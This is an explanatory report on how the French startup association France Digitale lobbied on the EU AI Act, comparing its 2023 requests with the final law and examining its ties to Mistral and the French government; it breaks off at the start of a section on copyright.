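# France Digitale's lobbying on the EU AI Act

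## What is France Digitale, and how does it lobby on the AI Act?

France Digitale is a French association of startups and venture capital investors. It runs events and services for its members and lobbies for them in Paris and Brussels. It has lobbied on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets rules for AI systems and models according to the risk they pose.

Thirty-three digital entrepreneurs and investors founded France Digitale on 2 July 2012, according to the French AI news site ActuIA. Its first co-presidents were Marc Menasé, who ran the online shop Menlook, and Marie Ekeland, a partner at the venture fund Elaia Partners. In a review of the first year that they sent to members in 2013, Menasé and Ekeland counted 21 startups and 12 venture capital firms among the founders. The founders complained that people in France knew little about what digital entrepreneurs could contribute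 and that the French economy was failing to produce new champions. In the review, Menasé and Ekeland named lobbying and building a community as the association's two main lines of work.

France Digitale first lobbied on tax. The government's budget bill for 2013 would have changed how France taxed the gains from selling a company, and entrepreneurs who called themselves the "Pigeons" revolted. More than 3,000 of them signed a manifesto to the president. France Digitale took part, and Ekeland later co-led a government working group on the taxation of entrepreneurs. According to Menasé and Ekeland, that group's proposals guided the complete rewrite of the capital gains article. This is a young lobby's account of its own success, in a document that also asks readers to recruit new members. Over the same period, the association sent six notes to ministers' offices and sometimes to members of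 parliament, each backed by a poll of its members.

### Members and leaders

Maya Noël, France Digitale's director general, testified under oath on 16 April 2026 to a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependencies. She said the association has two purposes, which are to defend its members' interests before French and European authorities and to help them grow by introducing them to investment funds and to large companies that might become customers (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 29*, 2026).

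Noël put the membership at more than 2,000 companies, all headquartered in France or elsewhere in Europe. That total appears to include investors, since France Digitale (2025) reported 1,800 startups and 200 investment funds in a consultation reply. Incubators can also join, but large corporations can only be partners.

Investors and entrepreneurs have shared power equally from the start. According to France Digitale's *Who are we?*, members elect a board of six entrepreneurs and six investors. One co-president is an entrepreneur, Frédéric Mazzella, who founded the car-sharing company BlaBlaCar. The other is an investor, Benoist Grossmann, who heads the investment manager of Eurazeo, a private equity group. The board also has an adviser on AI and sovereignty, Yann Lechelle of the software company :probabl.

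### The AI Act in outline

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring. High-risk systems must meet requirements before anyone sells or uses them. These are systems used in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices (Annex I), or for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, education and credit scoring (Annex III). Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to lighter transparency duties, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine or synthetic content. Most other AI systems face few new obligations.

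The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. These were often called foundation models during the negotiations. Parliament and the Council added the rules, which were not in the Commission's original proposal. Every provider of such a model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Most must also document the model and give information to the companies that build on it, though open-source models are partially exempt. The Act classifies the most capable models as posing systemic risk, and their providers must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. It presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations.

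Lobbyists had to reach the three EU institutions that made the AI Act. The European Commission drafted the proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, each adopted a position, then agreed on a common text with the Commission in closed negotiations called trilogues. France Digitale, which is based in Paris, could therefore lobby in Brussels directly or through the French government, which has a seat in the Council.

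| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the text |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves the text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans begin to apply |
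| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other duties apply, including those for Annex III high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex I products apply |

The dates from 2025 onwards follow the original timetable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that would delay and simplify some of the duties.

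### Makers and users of technology

At the April 2026 hearing, the inquiry's chair, Philippe Latombe, asked how many members were in difficulty. Noël answered by dividing the membership into companies that produce technology and companies that consume it. OVH produces cloud computing technology, while the health-appointment service Doctolib and the fantasy-football company Sorare use existing technology to offer a service. In Noël's account, Mazzella's company BlaBlaCar creates a market more than a technology, by matching drivers with passengers. Noël wanted the producers to receive long-term public funding for a sovereign technology supply.

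Latombe asked whether France had financed too many of the users. Noël thought it had not, because marketplaces and online services had built up the entrepreneurs and venture investors who could now fund a new generation of makers, including the AI company Mistral and the quantum computing companies Alice & Bob and Quandela.

The users' services run largely on American technology. Citing the association's annual barometer, Noël told the inquiry that more than 70% of members say they depend on American products. That survey may not measure the membership exactly. For the 2023 edition, France Digitale and EY (2023) collected answers from 500 startups that had a French head office, a technology business and no more than five years on the stock market, but membership was not required. If the later edition used a similar sample, the 70% describes French startups that answered the survey, many of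 them presumably members. The figure also covers dependence on American technology in general (cloud, office software, AI), so it does not show how many members build on American AI models.

Noël drew this distinction to talk about funding, but it also matters for the AI Act. A startup that sells software for screening job applicants, built on another company's language model, is the provider of a high-risk system and has to document and test it. This is easier if the model's developer must share information about how the model works and where it fails. Strict duties on model developers would therefore help the startup, unless they raised the price of the model or kept it out of Europe. A French company that trains models would carry those duties itself, and might prefer the law to regulate the final use. Both companies could belong to the same association, and an investor might own shares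 in both. The two companies would find it easy to agree on lower compliance costs, longer deadlines and help for small companies. They would find it much harder to agree on how to split the duties between the model and the application, which became the central dispute in the last months of negotiations on the Act.

### How it lobbies

France Digitale does some of its lobbying through joint statements with startup associations from other countries, as it did on the AI Act in March 2023. Outside AI, it has published a protest with other European startup organisations against a Hungarian bill to ban cultivated meat. A joint statement lets a French group speak in Brussels for more than French companies. But because the text has to suit every signatory, it is weaker evidence of what France Digitale wants than a paper it wrote alone.

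The association also publishes position papers under its own name, including one calling for a "28th regime", a single set of European company rules that startups could choose in place of national ones. It also answers the Commission's consultations. In its October 2025 reply on the planned European Innovation Act, for example, it asked for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a product under a regulator's supervision. It wanted them to be free for startups and open on the same terms across the EU, with a precise list of the obligations that participants could set aside. France Digitale quoted member companies by name in the reply. To argue that startups need data more than computing power, it cited its own survey of French AI startups, in which only 11% called access to computing power a challenge. The notes of 2012 and 2013 also used a poll of members to support the request.

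France Digitale gathers some of this material through studies. For one on whether Europe can compete in generative AI, it collected the views of 40 leading startups and investors. It also wrote a compliance guide to the AI Act with the consultancy Wavestone and the law firm Gide. The guide is more a service to companies than an attempt to change the law, but writing one is also a good way to learn where companies struggle with the text.

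France Digitale also meets public decision-makers in person. Noël's appearance before the inquiry covered topics from cloud computing to copyright. France Digitale's *AI Day 2026* announced a gathering of 2,000 people, including public decision-makers, in Paris in February 2026, under the patronage of President Emmanuel Macron. Presidential patronage places the association close to the government, though it is an honour and is little evidence of policy.

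### Access and spending

France Digitale is in the EU Transparency Register, where lobby groups declare their activities and budgets, under the number 479234015862-06. Members of the European Parliament declare their meetings separately. *David Cormand* (2026), from the tracking site MP of the Week, lists three meetings between Cormand, a French Green member, and France Digitale from May 2025 to May 2026. The subject was "digital files" on 7 May 2025, and the 28th regime and AI on 1 October 2025. The third meeting, on 12 May 2026, was about the "Digital Omnibus" and was declared under procedure number 2025/0360, which is the proposal on data and privacy rules. The AI amendment has a different number, 2025/0359. Cormand declared several meetings under that number in February and March 2026, including with the technology trade group CCIA Europe and the campaign network European Digital Rights,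 but none with France Digitale.

Cormand also met the privacy group noyb, the consumer organisation BEUC and Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, on the same day as the May 2026 meeting and about the same file, so that meeting was not special access. One member's diary is a small sample, and even a count of every member's diary would miss some contacts. Transparency International EU warns in *Who really has the EU's ear?* that members do not always log an organisation under its registered name.

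The largest technology companies lobby on a much larger scale than France Digitale. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) lists declared yearly spending on EU lobbying of €10 million or more for Meta, €9 million for Amazon, €8 million for Apple and €7 million for Microsoft. Companies report these sums themselves, and LobbyControl considers the register full of errors. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reported that spending by the whole digital industry rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. France Digitale lists 26 staff on its website, four of whom have titles in institutional, European or regulatory affairs.

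### Whom it speaks for

France Digitale says that it is independent and that this is rare, but it has taken American money, at least in the past. In 2013 it created a €200 membership for startups with very small revenues, and Menasé and Ekeland told members at the time that Google had agreed to pay half of each fee. The sums were small, and the deal is not evidence that Google or any other American company pays for its work on the AI Act. Corporate partners remain important to the association. Five of its 26 staff have partnerships or corporate relations in their job titles, while four work on public affairs.

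At the hearing, Latombe had more doubts about France Digitale's members than about its partners. During the debate on a 2024 digital law, some health startups had attacked SecNumCloud, France's security standard for cloud services, and argued that only Amazon's cloud would meet their needs. Latombe had checked and found that all of them were receiving free credits from Amazon. He questioned whether France Digitale's members were acting against the sovereignty it talked about.

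According to the Assemblée nationale record, Noël replied that the association's role is to defend French companies, that its members include French cloud providers, and that it encourages its other members to buy from those providers but cannot force them to. Startups choose American suppliers because they have to move fast and watch their cash. Noël called cloud credits an anticompetitive way of locking customers in, but said it was complicated to confront suppliers directly while depending on them. When Latombe then asked whether France Digitale had lobbied the finance ministry to soften the law's limits on those credits, Noël said it had not.

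The answer on credits was a candid account of the association's difficult position. Latombe was not satisfied, and complained later in the hearing that France Digitale wanted regulation enforced "only in one direction". Noël said France Digitale had campaigned hard for the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's laws on large online platforms, and wanted the EU to enforce them better. The heaviest duties in those laws fall on the largest platforms, most of them American, while the AI Act also applies to France Digitale's own members.

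## What did France Digitale ask for while the AI Act was being negotiated?

France Digitale's clearest requests are in a joint statement that European startup and AI associations issued on 13 March 2023, while Parliament was working out its position. Adigital, a Spanish digital-industry association, hosts the text under the title *European startup and AI associations call for an AI Act* (2023). The statement's two listed contacts, Agata Hidalgo and Thomas Barreau, worked for France Digitale, so it probably coordinated the statement, though the wording also had to suit its partners.

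The associations wanted a system to count as high-risk only if both the sector and the use were risky. They asked for permanent regulatory sandboxes that would give successful participants a presumption of conformity, and for an advisory forum appointed by an independent committee. They also opposed new provisions for ChatGPT. The statement is short and contains no draft legal wording, so it is unclear how several of these ideas would work.

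### When is a system high-risk?

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified any system with a purpose listed in Annex III as high-risk, however small its part in a decision. The associations proposed that a system should count as high-risk only if it operates in a high-risk sector and its use there is itself high-risk.

Their example compared a search engine that helps lawyers find past judgments with a virtual assistant that suggests the length of a prison sentence to a judge. Both belong to a risky sector, but only the assistant would be high-risk because of how it is used. If the search engine misses a judgment, the lawyer can look elsewhere, the other side may cite it, and a judge still has to weigh the arguments. If the assistant makes a mistake, the judge receives it as a ready-made answer, and a defendant may spend longer in prison.

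A search engine used by lawyers was probably outside the high-risk class already, because the Commission's list covered systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and lawyers are not a judicial authority. The case is harder when a judge uses the same search engine. The Commission's proposal would have made it high-risk, but it is unclear whether the associations' test would, because a ranking of precedents can steer a judgment without suggesting an outcome.

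The Commission had suggested a sector-and-use test in its February 2020 White Paper on AI, but with an exception that made recruitment software high-risk in every sector. The exception made sense because even a bakery chain, which is not in a risky sector, can use software to reject job applicants. The March statement has no such exception, so its test would work for recruitment only if employment counted as a sector. The statement also leaves open whether lawmakers would apply the test once, when they wrote the list, or each developer would apply it to its own product, which is easier to abuse.

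The Council had already moved in this direction in its December 2022 position, which exempted a listed system if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision. Hub France IA, another French association, with more than 150 members and partners, welcomed that flexibility in its *Position paper on general approach of the proposed Artificial intelligence Act* (2023), a month before the March statement.

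Campaign groups including Access Now and the consumer organisation BEUC opposed the idea. In a statement that Amnesty International (2023) published in September, they asked lawmakers to restore the Commission's wording. They warned that unscrupulous developers would escape the requirements and that national authorities lacked the resources to check developers' self-assessments.

### The survey behind the worry

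Much of the worry about the high-risk label came from the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022). The German initiative appliedAI ran the survey with Hub France IA and AI associations from five other countries; France Digitale did not run it. From mid-October to mid-November 2022, 113 startups in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden answered a questionnaire. Fifteen venture capital firms answered a separate one. Each startup was given a one-paragraph summary of the Act and a reference to its annexes, and was asked to place its flagship product in a risk class.

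About 33% chose high-risk. Another 15% were unsure, according to ActuIA, which is why the survey's organisers gave a range of 33% to 50%. The Commission's impact assessment had assumed 5% to 15%. Of the startups, 51% expected the Act to slow their AI development, while about 16% expected it to help their business. Of the investors, 73% (only about 11 firms) expected European AI startups to become less competitive.

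The answers on cost were less alarming, though the startups had trouble finding the money. Of the 63 that gave an estimate, half expected a cost within the Commission's range of €160,000 to €330,000, and just under a fifth expected to pay more.

The survey results depend on companies' own reading of a complicated draft law. More than a third had not studied the Act before the survey, and the organisers acknowledged that they did not control for how well respondents understood it. The questionnaire listed education and employment as high-risk areas, but the Act covers only certain uses in education, such as admissions and grading. A company selling timetabling software to schools could easily have ticked the high-risk box by mistake. The startups most worried about the Act may also have been the most likely to reply.

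The report also gives inconsistent figures for the share of startups that might leave the EU or stop working on AI, with 16% in the summary and around 12% in the body. The summary may have mistakenly used the share that expected to benefit, which was 16%. The survey is good evidence that startups feared being classified as high-risk, but much weaker evidence of how many would be.

One healthcare startup told the organisers about a system it was developing to warn intensive care staff of dangerous rises in a patient's brain pressure. Certification as a medical device would already cost €300,000 to €400,000 and mean waiting about a year. With the AI Act's requirements added, the company was considering dropping high-risk products to concentrate on its work in music and other creative fields. A company like this needs cheaper and faster compliance. The associations' two conditions would not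 have helped, because intensive care is a risky sector and predicting brain pressure is a risky use.

When France Digitale joined two other organisations to prepare startups for AI standards, Noël also said the new rules would make some AI projects more expensive and warned against underestimating the burden on the smallest companies, ActuIA reported.

### Sandboxes and the advisory forum

The March statement called for permanent sandboxes instead of ones tied to single projects. Authorities with technical and market expertise would run them under the same clear conditions across the EU and adapt them to startups' limited resources.

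The presumption of conformity was the most valuable part of the request. A company that passed the tests could sell its product as compliant, and a regulator who disagreed would have to show why. That would make months of supervised testing worthwhile and give a startup something to show cautious customers. But an authority tests only one version of a product, and AI products change often. A national authority keen to attract startups might also be too lenient, which would affect every other EU country.

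Some startups in the 2022 survey had more practical doubts about sandboxes. One said its product needed paying customers, who are outside the sandbox, and another feared having to disclose how it had solved technical problems.

Other startup lobbyists wanted much the same. In its letter of 12 June 2023, *Ensuring a fair and proportionate AI Act for startups*, Allied for Startups asked for free and harmonised sandboxes with a presumption of conformity. It also wanted startups on any advisory committee.

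The March statement went further on the advisory forum. It asked for members from civil society, business and academia, for an independent committee to appoint them, and for a rule requiring the planned AI Office to discuss the forum's opinions. Consumer and rights groups would have gained the same hearing as companies, so the statement was asking for more than lighter rules.

### Should the law regulate uses or models?

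OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than four months before the March statement. The associations asked lawmakers to avoid, where possible, writing provisions for each new AI application that caught the public's attention. They argued that the Commission's proposal already contained obligations for generative AI and that Parliament should build on those. The most relevant were the transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes. These duties protect people who use chatbots, but they give no information to startups that build products on someone else's model.

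Fourteen industry organisations, including the carmakers' association ACEA, also urged Parliament to stay close to the Commission's text, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament*.

Lawmakers were already moving in the opposite direction, as the law firm Taylor Wessing describes in *AI Act at risk* (2023). Under the French presidency, the Council applied some obligations to general-purpose AI that companies might use in high-risk systems. The Czech presidency then proposed applying all the high-risk obligations to it. On 14 June 2023, Parliament adopted a new article with obligations for foundation models, whatever their risk category.

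Six days later, France Digitale and other associations responded with a second joint statement, *For an AI Act promoting responsible AI Innovation in Europe* (2023). Its introduction is warmer in tone than in March. The associations welcomed the progress on startups and small companies, and asked negotiators to balance protecting users against startups' ability to innovate and compete globally. They also wrote that the "swift rise of certain AI systems" made it important for the law to stay relevant, which echoes the March request for lasting rules. The introduction takes no position on Parliament's new article, so it does not show whether France Digitale accepted or rejected duties on models. Allied for Startups had been blunter in its letter, warning that burdensome requirements for foundation models could hurt the startups that rely on them.

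In September 2023, CCIA Europe and 14 other associations expressed this unease as a principle, asking that any rules for foundation models cover only their high-risk applications and not the underlying technology. France Digitale's March text is similar in its emphasis on use and on the risk-based approach, but it is milder.

The argument for regulating uses is that the same language model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants. The ranking is the dangerous use, but a rule on the model imposes compliance work on its developer for both. Hub France IA added that several parties may build a pre-trained model together, especially in open source, and cannot foresee everything others will do with it. A rule about ranking job applicants should also outlast any particular ranking technique.

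The company making the application cannot always meet its duties alone. A startup that screens job applicants with another company's model can test whether its software treats men and women differently, but it cannot see the model's training data or fix a flaw in the model itself. Its test results may also no longer hold if the developer changes the model. Many startups might each have to work around a flaw that the developer could fix once.

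After the December 2023 deal, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small digital companies, welcomed strict rules for models above the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk. It argued in *AI Act* that these rules would give smaller companies legal certainty when building on those models. In an earlier open letter, in *Future Technologies & Artificial Intelligence*, it had complained of efforts to push responsibility from large developers onto smaller providers and users. Contracts could in theory solve this problem, but a startup has little bargaining power with a technology giant, so the alliance also welcomed template contract clauses that small companies could use.

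The alliance also had an interest here, because the rules it supported would fall on others. It noted that the criteria excluded small companies and that probably only three companies, all American, were over the threshold. Moreover, the extra duties above the threshold address systemic risk, while a recruitment startup mostly needs documentation. Article 53 requires that documentation separately, including from smaller model developers unless they qualify for the open-source exemption. The objection is therefore a better argument for modest information duties on most models than for strict duties on a few. The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, took roughly this position during the trilogues when it accepted transparency and data governance requirements for foundation models.

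The final Act places such duties on providers of general-purpose models. A company that only builds a system on someone else's model does not usually have them, so the duties may affect startups less than the 2022 survey seemed to suggest. In that survey, 45% of respondents described their own system as general-purpose.

Classifying systems by their use is a sensible way to decide which are high-risk. It is a weaker reason to exempt model developers from duties, because the rules on uses depend on information that only those developers have.

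### The December 2023 deal

Startup groups disagreed about the political agreement of 8 December. In *Startups concerned about last-minute requirements on GPAI models agreed in AI trilogues* (2023), Allied for Startups complained that the result differed enormously from the Commission's original risk-based approach. In *EAIF welcomes Landmark Agreement on AI Act* (2023), the European AI Forum, which represents AI entrepreneurs, congratulated the negotiators and expected more legal certainty. The German AI Association (2023) welcomed the deal overall but wanted to see the final rules on how model developers would share information with companies building on their models.

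*A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* (Meyer, 2023), a Fortune round-up of reactions, does not quote France Digitale. France Digitale's view also can't be inferred from those of the groups it does quote. Allied for Startups and DIGITAL SME both lobbied for small companies and wanted sandboxes, but they took opposite positions on the rules for models.

### The March requests and the final Act

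The table compares the March 2023 requests with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Request | Final Act | Result | Who else asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk only if sector and use are both risky | Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk | Partly met | Hub France IA backed the Council's similar exemption |
| Permanent, harmonised sandboxes suited to startups | Articles 57, 58 and 62 require at least one per country, under common rules, with free and priority access for startups | Met | Allied for Startups |
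| Presumption of conformity after a sandbox | Article 57 offers only written proof and an exit report | Refused | Allied for Startups |
| Independently appointed forum whose opinions the AI Office must discuss | Article 67 creates a forum, but the Commission appoints it and has no general duty to discuss its opinions | Partly met | Allied for Startups wanted startups on any such body |
| No new provisions for generative AI | Articles 51 to 56 create a new set of rules for general-purpose models | Refused | Fourteen industry organisations made a similar request |

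Under Article 6(3), whether a listed system is high-risk depends on what it contributes to a decision. It can escape the high-risk class if, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. The Act's recitals give searching and indexing files as examples of preparatory work, so a judge's search engine might well qualify, while a tool that suggests sentences would not. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The developer makes the first judgement, and must document it and register the system. Meyer reported that even CCIA, which criticised the deal, welcomed the chance to show that a system is not high-risk. Social Europe's *The AI Act* sides with the campaigners and warns that some dangerous applications may slip through. Products under Annex I follow separate criteria, which is another reason to count the request as only partly met.

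The associations got almost everything they asked for on sandboxes. The Commission had let governments decide whether to set them up, but the final Act requires them to. Parliament's June 2023 position also included the presumption of conformity, but negotiators dropped it in the trilogues. Companies must therefore still go through the conformity assessment, though authorities must take their exit reports "positively into account" and use them to speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent. During the tests, authorities may not fine a company for breaking the Act if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith.

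## How closely did France Digitale side with Mistral and the French government?

France Digitale agreed with the French government and Mistral, the Paris company that trains large language models, on the main dispute over the AI Act in 2023. All three wanted the Act to regulate how people use AI and to leave the models themselves largely unregulated. France Digitale had taken this position before Mistral existed, though, and there is little evidence that the three planned their lobbying together. On copyright, France Digitale has defended Mistral in public but has also proposed a levy that Mistral would have to pay.

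### The dispute of November 2023

By October 2023, the trilogue negotiators were discussing a tiered system in which the most capable foundation models would face the heaviest duties. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, the ideas for the top tier included regular checks by independent auditors.

At a Council working group meeting on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's negotiators then walked out of the talks. European elections were due in June 2024, and without an agreement before then, the whole Act could have failed.

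Later that month the three governments set out their alternative in a non-paper, an informal document that states a negotiating position. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Each developer would have to draw up a model card, a short document on what its model can do and where it fails. There would be no sanctions at first, but penalties could come later if developers kept breaking the codes. A startup building on a model would have learned something about it from the card, but would have had little help if the card was vague or wrong.

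Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after 36 hours of talks. France had failed to keep binding duties for models out of the Act, but it had more success in keeping them light. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) complained that the deal dropped most of the obligations Parliament had wanted, such as checks on fundamental rights, and left mainly transparency rules. Only models above a computing threshold had heavier duties, and by the Observatory's count GPT-4 was the only such model. The final Act kept codes as a way for companies to show that they comply, but the duties themselves are legally binding.

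President Macron was still unhappy and complained a few days after the deal that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France accepted the text on 2 February 2024, when the EU governments' ambassadors approved it unanimously.

### Mistral's argument and Cédric O

Mistral was very small when it began lobbying. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the National Assembly inquiry into digital dependencies that he and two co-founders had started it on 28 April 2023 with about fifteen other people (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). Within just over two months, its representatives had met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department.

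Cédric O, Mistral's public affairs adviser in Paris, advised the president and the prime minister on the digital economy from 2017 and was minister for digital affairs from 2019 to May 2022. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026) describes him as a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral from April 2023, and its public affairs adviser until February 2024. He therefore had both that role and a financial interest in the company throughout the trilogues.

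O wrote in 2023 that Parliament's rules for foundation models were "counterproductive" and would in effect prohibit European language models. In June 2023, he helped start an open letter that 150 European companies signed. The letter warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks for companies that develop or use foundation models, and of a productivity gap with the United States.

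O explained his reasoning more fully to the inquiry in May 2026. He said that no law regulates hammers, but the law forbids hitting someone with one. A powerful model might help the weather service study clouds or just recommend cat videos, so he saw no sense in regulating it for its power alone. He would accept very strong obligations for companies that work in a risky field or have enough users to shape a market. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, objected to the comparison, saying that a hammer does not decide where to strike.

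O also said, wrongly, that developers above the computing threshold must request authorisation. The Act requires them to notify the Commission but not to wait for its authorisation.

Mensch's argument was more about cost. He told the inquiry that Mistral had five people working on compliance, which a company of 1,000 could afford, but that the same burden would frighten someone starting out. In his view, regulation therefore favours large companies even when lawmakers intend it to help European startups. France Digitale makes much the same case for its members. The argument is weaker against the heaviest duties on models, since few small companies can pay for the training runs that trigger them. O answered that powerful models will become easier to train, so smaller companies may cross the threshold later.

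Mistral had unusual access for a company of its size. Macron invited it to dinner at the Élysée Palace together with Dust, another French AI startup. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and Macron had made an announcement based on it the next. O and Mensch both sat on the government's advisory committee on generative AI, alongside Google, Meta and large French companies.

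The role of O, a former minister, drew criticism. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France's transparency authority had forbidden him to lobby his former colleagues in government. PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government's Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023) reported that French senators attacked the government's negotiating position in December 2023, in part because of O's alleged influence. Critics also recalled that, as a minister in 2022, O had said "we need more regulation".

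O told the inquiry that his positions had not changed. His 2022 remark is consistent with that, because he was defending a separate European framework in general and could still have opposed rules on models. His account of the timing is less convincing. He said the provisions he objected to had appeared in September 2023, but the open letter he helped start had already attacked the rules on foundation models in June.

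### Agreement or coordination?

France Digitale's joint statement of March 2023 asked lawmakers to avoid new provisions for each popular AI application. Mistral was founded six weeks later, so France Digitale did not get the idea from Mistral's lobbying. The association was more explicit after the December deal, telling Euronews that it had called for regulating the uses of the technology, not the technology itself, and that the agreed rules amounted to regulating mathematics.

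| | Before the deal | On the final rules |
|---|---|---|
| France Digitale | Avoid new provisions for generative AI and build on the Commission's text (March 2023) | They amount to regulating mathematics (December 2023) |
| Mistral | Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models (O, 2023) | "Perfectly manageable for us" (Mensch, early 2024) |
| French government | Codes of conduct with no sanctions at first (November 2023) | Accepted on 2 February 2024 |

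France Digitale was harsher about the result than Mistral. This may be partly because France Digitale reacted within days, while Mensch spoke once the details were known. As an association, France Digitale also had to consider companies that did not exist yet, whereas Mistral could judge the text by its effect on its own models.

France Digitale, Mistral and the French government all preferred to regulate uses of AI, but so did many others. Minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained show that Microsoft asked the Commission in March 2023 to regulate risky applications instead of the technology behind them. OpenAI had made the same argument to EU officials shortly before ChatGPT came out, and Aleph Alpha, a German company that trains language models, also took this position. Such a common argument is very weak evidence of coordination. A joint paper, shared draft or joint meeting would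 be much stronger evidence. The non-paper is evidence of that kind for France, Germany and Italy, and the Élysée dinner shows direct contact between Mistral and the president. France Digitale issued its known 2023 statements on the Act with other startup and AI associations.

It is unclear whether France Digitale or any of its officers signed the June 2023 open letter or the DIGITALEUROPE statement of 23 November 2023, so neither text can count as the association's position. The letter, which is sometimes treated as the voice of French tech, was initiated by Airbus chairman René Obermann, Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of the venture fund La Famiglia, and O. An officer who signed it for their own company would not have committed the association. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade body for the digital industry, issued its statement with national associations and backed the approach of the three governments.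 When Le Monde (2023) described the debate on general-purpose models in October, the lobby it placed beside Macron and Mistral was Numeum, a separate association of digital companies.

Mistral's membership of France Digitale is also unconfirmed. France Digitale (2026) says its members include "model providers", and its director general, Maya Noël, has named Mistral among France's new makers of technology, but neither statement shows that Mistral is a member. The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (2024), heard both organisations for its opinion on generative AI and listed them separately. This doesn't rule out membership, since a member can also give its own evidence.

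France Digitale had reasons to support Mistral whether or not Mistral paid it a membership fee. Half of its board are investors, who would benefit if a French AI company grew large and made the country more attractive to capital. Its members that use AI might also welcome a European supplier, but they had less reason to support the codes of conduct in the non-paper.

### Breton's criticism and the research on lobbying

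The sharpest criticism of Mistral came from Thierry Breton, the French European commissioner responsible for the AI Act. He spoke to startups and technology investors in Marseille in late November 2023, at an event held by the newspaper La Tribune. *Empower Ambitions* (2023), a blog post by the software company HyScaler, paraphrases him as saying that Mistral's lobbying was normal but defended its business interests, not the public interest. Breton contrasted Mistral with Kyutai, a new AI laboratory funded by French entrepreneurs and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, which he said served the public good.

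A public affairs manager from a French technology company, who was in the audience, objected anonymously that the public could use Mistral's work just as freely as Kyutai's. This is fair for Mistral's open models, which anyone could download and modify. But it doesn't answer Breton's point about the lobbying, because a company can give a model away and still save money if the law imposes fewer obligations on its developer. Breton was talking about Mistral, and his remark can't simply be extended to the association whose members he may have been addressing.

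Corporate Europe Observatory made a broader case in *Byte by byte*, using data on Parliament members' declared meetings that the website Parltrack had collected on 12 October 2023. It searched two fields of each entry for "artificial intelligence" and similar terms in any language, then used public information to sort the lobbyists by type. Of 277 meetings on AI in 2023, 185 were with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

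The counts are good evidence of unequal access but less useful for measuring influence. Of the 277 meetings, 225 took place before Parliament's vote in June 2023, and Parliament then adopted duties for foundation models that the largest companies disliked. Corporate Europe Observatory replies that the earlier drafts were stricter. A keyword search also misses vague entries, such as the one for David Cormand's 2025 meeting with France Digitale on "digital files". In its 2024 article, Corporate Europe Observatory puts the corporate share of high-level Commission meetings in 2023 at 78%, lower than the 87% implied by the earlier figures, and does not explain the difference.

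The 2024 article drew on research by two partner groups, the Observatoire des Multinationales in France and LobbyControl in Germany. It argued that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had been decisive because they won over their governments. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In lobby papers obtained by LobbyControl, the company argued that the law should regulate applications rather than models, a position the German government took up.

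In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that many people involved in the negotiations had noticed Big Tech lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing its "dirty work". Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. In June, Bertuzzi reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (2024) that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said the talks took "some months of work", so they overlapped with Mistral's lobbying. The overlap is a reason to doubt Mistral's talk of independence from American technology, but it does not show that Microsoft directed the lobbying, and Mistral had an obvious reason of its own to oppose the rules.

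Neither of Corporate Europe Observatory's investigations names France Digitale. Any France Digitale meetings in the sample would be among those with trade associations. In the 2024 article, the companies comment on the Act but not on the accusation. Mensch found the final text manageable, and Aleph Alpha's chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, said that a lot of work had led to "significant improvements on the finish line". Mensch came closer to answering the accusation in his 2026 testimony, where he said that every new rule sets off a round of lobbying over how to apply it, and that American companies win because they have far more lobbyists in Brussels.

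### Copyright

EU copyright law lets companies copy works for automated analysis, known as text and data mining, unless the rightholder opts out. AI developers rely on this exception to train models, so they share an interest in opposing tighter copyright rules. They can still disagree about who should pay authors.

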